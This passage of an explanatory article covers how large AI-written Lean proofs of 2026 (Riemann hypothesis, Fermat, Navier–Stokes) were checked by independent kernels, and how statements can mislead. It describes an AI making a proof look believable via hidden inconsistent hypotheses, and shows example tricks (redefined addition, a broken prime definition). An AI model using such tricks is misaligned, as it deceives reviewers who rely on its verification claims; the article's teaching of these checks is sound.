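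Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's logic, so Breitner has to make each change in con-leche too and repair the proof. This extra work also tests each change, because a rule that broke consistency would make the proof impossible to repair.

### con-ron and the compiler

con-leche's theorem is about its Lean source code. What runs on the computer is the output of Lean's compiler, together with Lean's runtime and its library for large numbers. None of these is verified, so con-leche's guarantee is weaker than Candle's here. The overflowing reference counter that Lean's developers fixed in August was a bug of this kind.

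To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, carries out con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron doesn't use Lean's compiler or runtime, so if con-leche accepted a false proof because of a bug in either, con-ron would accept it only if the proof also exploited a matching bug in Rust. De Moura considers this very unlikely.

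The two programs offer much less protection if the mistake lies elsewhere. They use the same algorithm, so an error in the consistency theorem's definitions would affect both. They also got identical scores in the arena. For a second opinion on the algorithm, nanoda is a better choice than con-ron, although con-ron is faster, taking 9.55 minutes on Mathlib.

### How far lean4lean has come

The verification of lean4lean goes by a longer route. Carneiro first writes down Lean's typing rules as a mathematical definition. One proof then has to show that the rules are consistent, and another that the program follows them. The definition covers a simplified language with only six kinds of expression: variables, universes, constants, functions, function applications and "for all" types. A single relation handles both typing and equality. It has the form

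Γ ⊢ e₁ ≡ e₂ : α,

meaning that under the assumptions Γ, the expressions e₁ and e₂ are equal members of α. To say that e has type α, one writes that e equals itself in α.

In the published paper, Carneiro proves basic facts about this relation and verifies some representative functions of the checker. The main gap is inductive types. Each inductive declaration adds the rules of its recursor to the logic as new equalities. The definition allows such additions but doesn't yet specify which ones are valid. The Collatz bug, which lean4lean shared, was in this part. De Moura wrote in August that the consistency proof still did not cover inductive types, and that anyone trying to complete the proof would have discovered the bug.

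In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that the proofs about the logic were finished, but that only AI had done them and they were not yet published. A finished proof would be valuable even alongside con-leche, because lean4lean closely follows the official C++ code. It would be the best available evidence that the official kernel's method is correct, but it would not rule out mistakes in how the C++ code implements that method.

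### Is the argument circular?

con-leche's consistency proof is itself a Lean proof, and Lean's official kernel checked it. If that kernel has a soundness bug, the proof might be wrong, so it may look as if nothing has been gained.

With con-leche, a user no longer has to worry about whether a bug in the official kernel could let through some false proof that someone submits. The official kernel only has to be right about one proof, which stays the same whatever an attacker submits. Other kernels can check that proof too. The arena includes a 669 MB file named `con-leche`, which 27 of the 36 checkers accept, including nanoda and lean4lean. If the file contains the consistency proof, as its name suggests, an error would have to get past several separately written programs. These extra checks are worth having because an AI wrote the proof by searching for something Lean would accept.

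Checking the proof in a different proof assistant would be better still. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) point out that formalizing Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, would give a Lean kernel verified outside Lean. They expect this to take considerable work.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A Lean proof that Lean's whole logic is consistent therefore has to assume something that Lean can't prove. con-leche's theorem assumes that the set theory behind its model is consistent. Candle needs a similar assumption, since HOL4 and HOL Light use essentially the same logic.

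### How strong Lean's logic is

Results by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro show that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics, is consistent with the added assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built up below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Carneiro's model uses these cardinals to interpret Lean's universes, which are levels of types that each sit inside a larger one. A single proof uses only finitely many levels, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists routinely work with much larger cardinals and have found no contradiction.

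Lean's logic is strong even without its three standard axioms. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean's type theory, assuming only the law of excluded middle, can prove the consistency of ZF (ZFC without choice). The proof uses none of the three axioms and only two universes above the propositions. Most of Lean's strength therefore comes from built-in rules, which an axiom report never lists.

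Consistency doesn't guarantee that theorems are true, either. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, then so is this theory, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, yet it proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. This raises the question of whether Lean, even if it is consistent, could prove false statements about numbers.

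They rule this out for anyone who accepts the set theory. They show that Lean proves a statement of second-order arithmetic, which concerns natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves it. Their main example is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A mathematician who trusts the set theory and sees a valid Lean proof of the conjecture should therefore believe it.

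The proof has two directions. For the first, Lean can represent a set as a tree whose branches lead to its members, and build a model of set theory from such trees. Bresolin and Mamino show that the natural numbers in this model match Lean's own Nat, so a theorem about one carries over to the other. They have checked this direction in Lean. For the second, they take Carneiro's model of Lean's types as sets and show that Nat becomes the ordinary natural numbers. The matching step is needed because Lean can also build models of ZFC whose "numbers" include a code for a proof that ZFC is inconsistent, which Nat does not contain if ZFC is consistent.

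### `lake check` and its paranoid mode

Lean 4.35.0 introduced a command that makes these kernels easy to run on a whole project:

```
lake check
lake check --paranoid
```

The first exports the project and replays it with `leanchecker`. The process runs in a sandbox unless the user turns it off. With `--paranoid`, the command runs all the kernels in this table:

| Kernel | Written in | Formal proof | What it adds |
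|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | None | The reference |
| Official, hardened | C++ | None | Stops if it detects corrupted memory |
| nanoda | Rust | None | Separately written logic |
| lean4lean | Lean | Partial | Extra checks on basic definitions |
| con-leche | Lean | Everything it accepts has a model | No programming mistakes in the checking algorithm |
| con-ron | Rust | Carries out con-leche's algorithm | Doesn't rely on Lean's compiler or runtime |

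`lake check` has no challenge file, so it can't establish that the project proves the intended statement. Users still need `lake comparator` for that. De Moura also warns that checking an entire export from scratch doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Lean's developers plan a more compact export format and external checkers that can re-check only what has changed.

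### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

The zeta function is defined for every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, partly because it determines how evenly the primes are spread.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof, a Lean library of 17 million lines whose only direct dependency is Mathlib. It was too long for anyone to read in a day, but many people could check it with software. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published the results as they came in, with logs, cryptographic hashes and the exported proof so that anyone could repeat the checks.

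#### The axioms and the kernels

All 175,187 of the library's modules compiled without errors under Lean 4.33.1. `#print axioms` listed only the three standard axioms for each of the library's five main theorems, so the proof uses no native evaluation. This matters because Lean 4.33.1 still had the string bug behind Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that false proof needs a native axiom. A further check found 15 declared axioms in the whole environment, all in Lean's own basic library.

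By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland had these results from the kernels:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official (`leanchecker`) | Every compiled module | Accepts | Done by about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepts | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, development version | Full export | Accepts | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every compiled module | Accepts | Done by about 21:55 UTC |
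| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Full export | Declined | |
| Official, normal and hardened | Full export | Still running | |

The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they didn't yet support one of its inductive types. The newer con-leche supported the type and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations. lean4lean at first ran out of steps on five modules that make the kernel do long calculations, but they passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

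The official kernel appears twice because replaying compiled modules doesn't protect against a crafted `.olean` file like Hanson's, while checking the export does. The export was 61.6 GB, and the single-threaded official kernel took much longer to check it than the others did.

That run finished by the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November, reports that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other independent checkers accepted the export. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. The communities declared full confidence in the proof.

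These acceptances are not all independent evidence, because con-ron repeats con-leche's algorithm and lean4lean follows the official kernel. But a false proof would have had to get past the official kernel and nanoda, which were written by different people, as well as a kernel proved never to accept a false proof. The consistency proof also answers the doubt about whether Lean's rules themselves contain a contradiction, which no number of unverified kernels could settle.

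#### The statement

Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and Sutherland confirms that Alpöge proved exactly that statement. The definition says that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because Lean functions must have a value at every input, and the value Mathlib gives zeta at 1 is arbitrary.

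The definition is short, but it relies on Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function, which an untrusted library could have altered. Sutherland therefore confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The community also wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Two separate tools, comparator and con-leche's `--compare` mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

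This avoided the usual weakness of AI-written projects, where the statement comes from the same source as the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Alpöge's library has four other main theorems, including the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The same tools matched these to the challenge file, but the joint statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis.

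#### Why consistency is enough here

For this theorem, one doesn't even need to believe that Lean's set theory is true, only that it is consistent. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if, for every whole number n ≥ 1, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

If the hypothesis were false, some particular n would break this inequality, and Lean could check this with a finite calculation. Lean could then prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. This argument doesn't work for the twin prime conjecture, because no finite calculation can show that there are no more twin primes. To trust a Lean proof of that conjecture, one would need Bresolin and Mamino's stronger result.

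## What was checked in the large AI-written proofs of 2026

Most other large AI-written proofs of 2026 were harder to check than the Riemann hypothesis proof or had fewer people checking them. In the November post for mathematicians, Xena, Kevin Buzzard's blog, sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially an AI-generated one:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
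2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Do other kernels accept it?

Software can answer the last three questions, but the first needs a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Artificial Wasteland checked 26 of its own Lean files against the same questions. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

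### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean version of the argument in eleven days. The Lean version was a good test of whether anyone can check a proof this long, but it settled no serious doubt about the theorem, because Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files in the Lean version, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib, although its typical file is only a third as long as Mathlib's.

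According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that handles each theorem separately. When a proof relies on other theorems, Prove2Me compiles it using only their statements, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. This lets many agents work in parallel, but all the pieces can compile without forming a complete proof. For example, if one agent proves A from B and another proves B from A, both arguments are valid but neither theorem has been proved.

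Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorem depends on which, and this graph is meant to contain no such circles. It marked the final theorem as proved at 10 p.m. on 17 August. About 25 minutes later, one of the agents warned the team not to call the theorem formalized until an independent re-check had finished. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the checks that followed:

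1. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source outside the platform. The plan for this step included confirming that each proof matched its statement, used only the standard axioms and the theorems it had declared, and was not part of a circle.
2. A day later, the team built everything as one Lean project. This build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. It also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.
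3. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel.
4. nanoda accepted every declaration.

Anthropic had patched nanoda to make it faster. The patches are public and don't change its typing rules, but a speed-up can still introduce a soundness bug, as happened with the hash collisions in Lean's own kernel. Running an unmodified nanoda would remove this small doubt.

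Buzzard was the first outsider known to have tried the checks. He tried to compile the code in a sandbox on his own machine, which quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code compiled there in nearly 20 times the time Mathlib takes, and that comparator accepted it.

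All four questions therefore have good answers for this proof. Buzzard confirmed most of them himself, but on hardware owned by the company whose proof he was checking. This hardly matters for a theorem that number theorists have believed for thirty years, but somebody should repeat the checks on their own machine when a theorem is disputed. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 core-hours, which a university could provide. Tomar's kernel-only proof about matrix multiplication took roughly a thousand times as many core-hours.

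### Navier–Stokes and Euler

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling whether smooth motion always continues or can break down, and its official description allows four answers, A to D. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

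OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the guide to the Lean code, summarizes the theorems. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution continues forever. Statement C applies this to fluid in all of space and considers only solutions whose energy stays bounded, while Statement D applies it to fluid in a space that repeats in every direction. For the Euler equations, which have no viscosity, another theorem constructs a smooth starting velocity that leads to a breakdown in finite time without any outside force.

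The repository comes with comparator challenges for these theorems. The proof is small enough for many kernels to check. The Lean Kernel Arena has a test, `navier-stokes-euler`, whose name matches the repository's. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, eight decline it or run out of time, and lean4lean wrongly rejects it. Of the 27 that accept it, 21 accepted none of the arena's invalid proofs. The official kernel takes 11.2 minutes, nanoda about 8 minutes and the fastest checker about 16 seconds.

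None of this helps if the challenge file has the wrong definitions. Stating C requires a Lean definition of a smooth solution with bounded energy. Since C claims that no such solution exists, a definition that is too strict makes it easier to prove. If the definition mistakenly required both ∇·u = 0 and ∇·u = 1, no motion would satisfy it, and C would be trivially true. An auditor has to look for the opposite mistake in the Euler theorem. That theorem claims that a certain solution exists, so a definition that is too loose, such as one that omits ∇·u = 0, would make it easier to prove.

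### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much broader release of 722 papers on problems from many fields. According to Xena, around 45% of the papers have Lean code. Several papers can belong to one result, and counted by result, 290 theorems have code.

For about 38 of these 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which is not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls it an impressive result in its own right. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

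OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished when the company decided to publish, so it released what it had. But readers can easily miss that the main theorems may not be covered, because *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, puts the same "Lean" badge on every group of papers that has a formalization, whether the code proves the main theorem or a corollary. An axiom report would not reveal the gap either, because it would be clean and correct for the corollary.

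The rest of the release has weaker support. According to the repository's notes, the papers are at different stages of verification, and results without Lean code could have problems. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. A kernel is very good at catching such errors, since a term with the wrong sign rarely has the type the next step requires.

By 12 November, nobody had systematically checked the whole collection against the four questions. Buzzard had no reason to think any proof would fail. The repository contains comparator challenges, so a group with enough computers could run most of the tests. The first question will take longer because OpenAI supplied the challenge files as well as the proofs. Comparator can confirm that a proof matches its challenge, but not that the challenge matches the paper. Someone has to read the remaining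 250 or so statements, which come from too many fields for one person to judge them all.

OpenAI's newest release is six papers, dated 4 December, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, and for these a reader still has to rely on the written arguments.

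### Why size is a problem for other kernels

Independent checking worked for the Fermat proof and the Riemann hypothesis proof, but neither is the largest Lean project any more. Apart from the Riemann hypothesis proof, the figures below come from de Moura:

| Project | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million |
| Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library | Over 3 million |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | Over 13 million |
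| Riemann hypothesis proof | 17 million |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | Over 50 million |

The last one generalizes a conjecture about how much a single bit, computed from a random string, can reveal about a noisy copy of that string. Some people in the Lean community have proposed libraries of more than a billion lines.

Lean can compile a project file by file and keep the results, so it recompiles only what a change affects. An external kernel normally reads one export file containing the whole development and checks it from the beginning every time. The export files for Mathlib and the Riemann hypothesis proof take up roughly 2.4 to 3.6 GB per million lines. At that rate, a project with 50 million lines would need between 120 and 180 GB, and a library with a billion lines would need around three terabytes. Correcting one lemma would mean exporting and checking the whole development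 again.

De Moura proposes two remedies, binary export formats and incremental checking. A binary format stores numbers the way a computer uses them rather than as text, so the file is smaller and faster to read, but the kernel still has to check every proof in it. Incremental checking could save far more work, because the checker would record the declarations it has accepted and recheck only those that a change affects. If someone rewrites the proof of a lemma without changing its statement, the theorems that use the lemma usually don't need another check.

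Prove2Me already works in this way, and the Fermat project shows what else is necessary. Someone has to confirm that the separately checked pieces fit together without circular dependencies. When a proof changes, the axiom report has to be recomputed for everything that depends on it, because the new proof may use an axiom that the old one did not. The record of accepted declarations must also be kept where the proof's author cannot change it. Rocq's manual contains a similar warning about skipping libraries that an earlier run has checked.

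Some of the difficulty comes from how AI agents write proofs. In a later conversation with the team, Claude reported that about a fifth of all lines in the Fermat proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Each agent had proved its theorem in isolation, and restating a lemma was easier than finding an existing copy. Removing the copies would reduce the computing needed for every later check.

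Large proofs are also hard to update for new versions of Lean. Moving the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. This difficulty also affects security, because fixes for kernel bugs arrive in new versions. An export file avoids most of the problem, because a repaired kernel can check an old export without recompiling the source, as long as it can still read the format.

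### A true theorem that looks false

However many kernels accept a proof, they all check it against the statement as Lean translated it. Rute's redefined addition shows how far this can be from what a person reads. Two lines are enough:

```
instance times : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem surprise : 1 + 0 = 0 := rfl
```

In Lean, `+` stands for a general function that works on many types, and a record called an instance fixes what it does on each one. The first line adds an instance for the natural numbers in which "addition" is multiplication. Lean tries the newest instance first, so it translates the theorem into the first of the following statements instead of the second. Both leave out the types:

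```
HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd times) 1 0 = 0
HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd instAddNat) 1 0 = 0
```

Lean's editor displays both statements as `1 + 0 = 0`, but the first means 1 · 0 = 0, which is true. A reader without a trusted challenge file to compare against can find the trick by turning on `pp.explicit`, which makes Lean print the hidden arguments.

Misleading definitions can also sit in plain view. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not managed to prove since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This file appears to state it:

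```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ n → 1 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ n

theorem goldbach : ∀ n, 2 < n → 2 ∣ n →
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
```

The definition requires every divisor d of n to lie between 1 and n, when it should require d to be either 1 or n. Every divisor of a positive number lies in that range, so every number greater than 1 counts as "prime", and the theorem can be proved just by taking p = 2 and q = n − 2. For n = 100, this gives 2 + 98. All six kernels in `lake check --paranoid` would accept that proof because it is valid under this definition, so adding a seventh would not catch the mistake.

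In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested tricks like these with seven small files, all of which built in Lean 4.34.1. One was an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appeared to prove 2 + 2 = 5, and one treated 1 as a prime number.

| Trick | Files | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
| Axioms or placeholders | 2 | The axiom report |
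| Skipping the kernel | 1 | Replay |

The three files with misleading definitions passed every automated kernel check, including one by nanoda.

A false assumption can also hide outside the theorem. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as one of the simplest ways for an AI to make a proof look believable. Lean's `variable` command announces hypotheses that later theorems can share, and `include` adds them to every theorem that follows:

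```
variable (h : 2 < 1)
include h

theorem twin_primes : ∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧
    Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  absurd h (by decide)
```

The theorem states only that there are infinitely many twin primes if 2 is less than 1. In a long file, the first two lines could be hundreds of lines above the theorem. Rute had seen few such cases by December 2025. The command `#check twin_primes` would reveal the hypothesis because it prints the full statement.

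### When a proof is evidence for its own statement

Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and the mistake is noticed as soon as someone tries to prove it. The mistake in the Goldbach file is worse because it makes the theorem easier to prove. A reader who has a finished proof can therefore mostly concentrate on errors that weaken the statement.

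This matters most when the definitions are too long to read quickly. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 affect the theorem's meaning. Those lines include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

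Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This evidence is convincing for one kind of mistake. The theorem claims that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list and would be a counterexample, so no valid proof could exist. But the proof doesn't rule out entries that are too broad. If one entry covered every simple group of a certain size instead of one particular group, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines to check for such entries.

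Small test theorems can help catch wrong definitions. For the Goldbach file, an auditor could try to prove in Lean that 4 is not prime. This should be easy, but it would be impossible here because the file's definition makes `IsPrime 4` true. An AI can easily write many such tests, but a definition can pass them all and still be wrong elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, therefore carries a notice that people still have to verify whether its statements match the originals, even though Lean's kernel has type-checked the code.

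### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

If the kernels are sound and the definitions are right, a valid Lean proof proves the formal theorem in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release, even if the agents formalized a completely different argument from the one in the paper. The objection that the Lean and written proofs may differ therefore doesn't affect whether the formal theorem is true.

The objection is stronger as a warning about the paper, because a Lean proof that takes a different route is no evidence that the written argument is free of gaps. Anyone who wants to reuse a technique from the paper, or the estimates in one of its lemmas, should check whether the Lean code contains that step.

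A Lean check also does not necessarily cover everything in an announcement. OpenAI describes a fluid that begins at rest and a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The theorem, as OpenAI summarizes it, is only that for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth force, there is no lasting smooth solution, which is what the prize problem asks for. Its statement includes no vortex and does not require the fluid to start at rest, so the Lean check does not by itself confirm either detail.

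In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared Anthropic's proof with the papers behind it. One AI agent compared selected results with their Lean versions, and a second agent challenged its findings. The Lean proof follows the broad strategy of the original proof, but some intermediate theorems cover only the special curves the argument needs, and others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in the papers or the Lean code.

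These differences cannot weaken the final theorem, because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. But they do limit what else people can use from the project. For example, its "Ribet's theorem" is a restricted version of the usual result, and the project's documentation warns against citing it as a formalization of the general theorem. Doing so would be the same mistake as taking the Lean code for paper 194 to be a proof of Lech's conjecture.

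For some mathematicians, even a perfect match would not be enough. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He does not consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Most people will have to treat a proof of 13 million lines as he treats claims verified in Lean. Unlike with most appeals to authority, anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof, but a successful check only gives a reason to believe the theorem. Buzzard is continuing his own Fermat project partly for this reason. He promised its funders a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.
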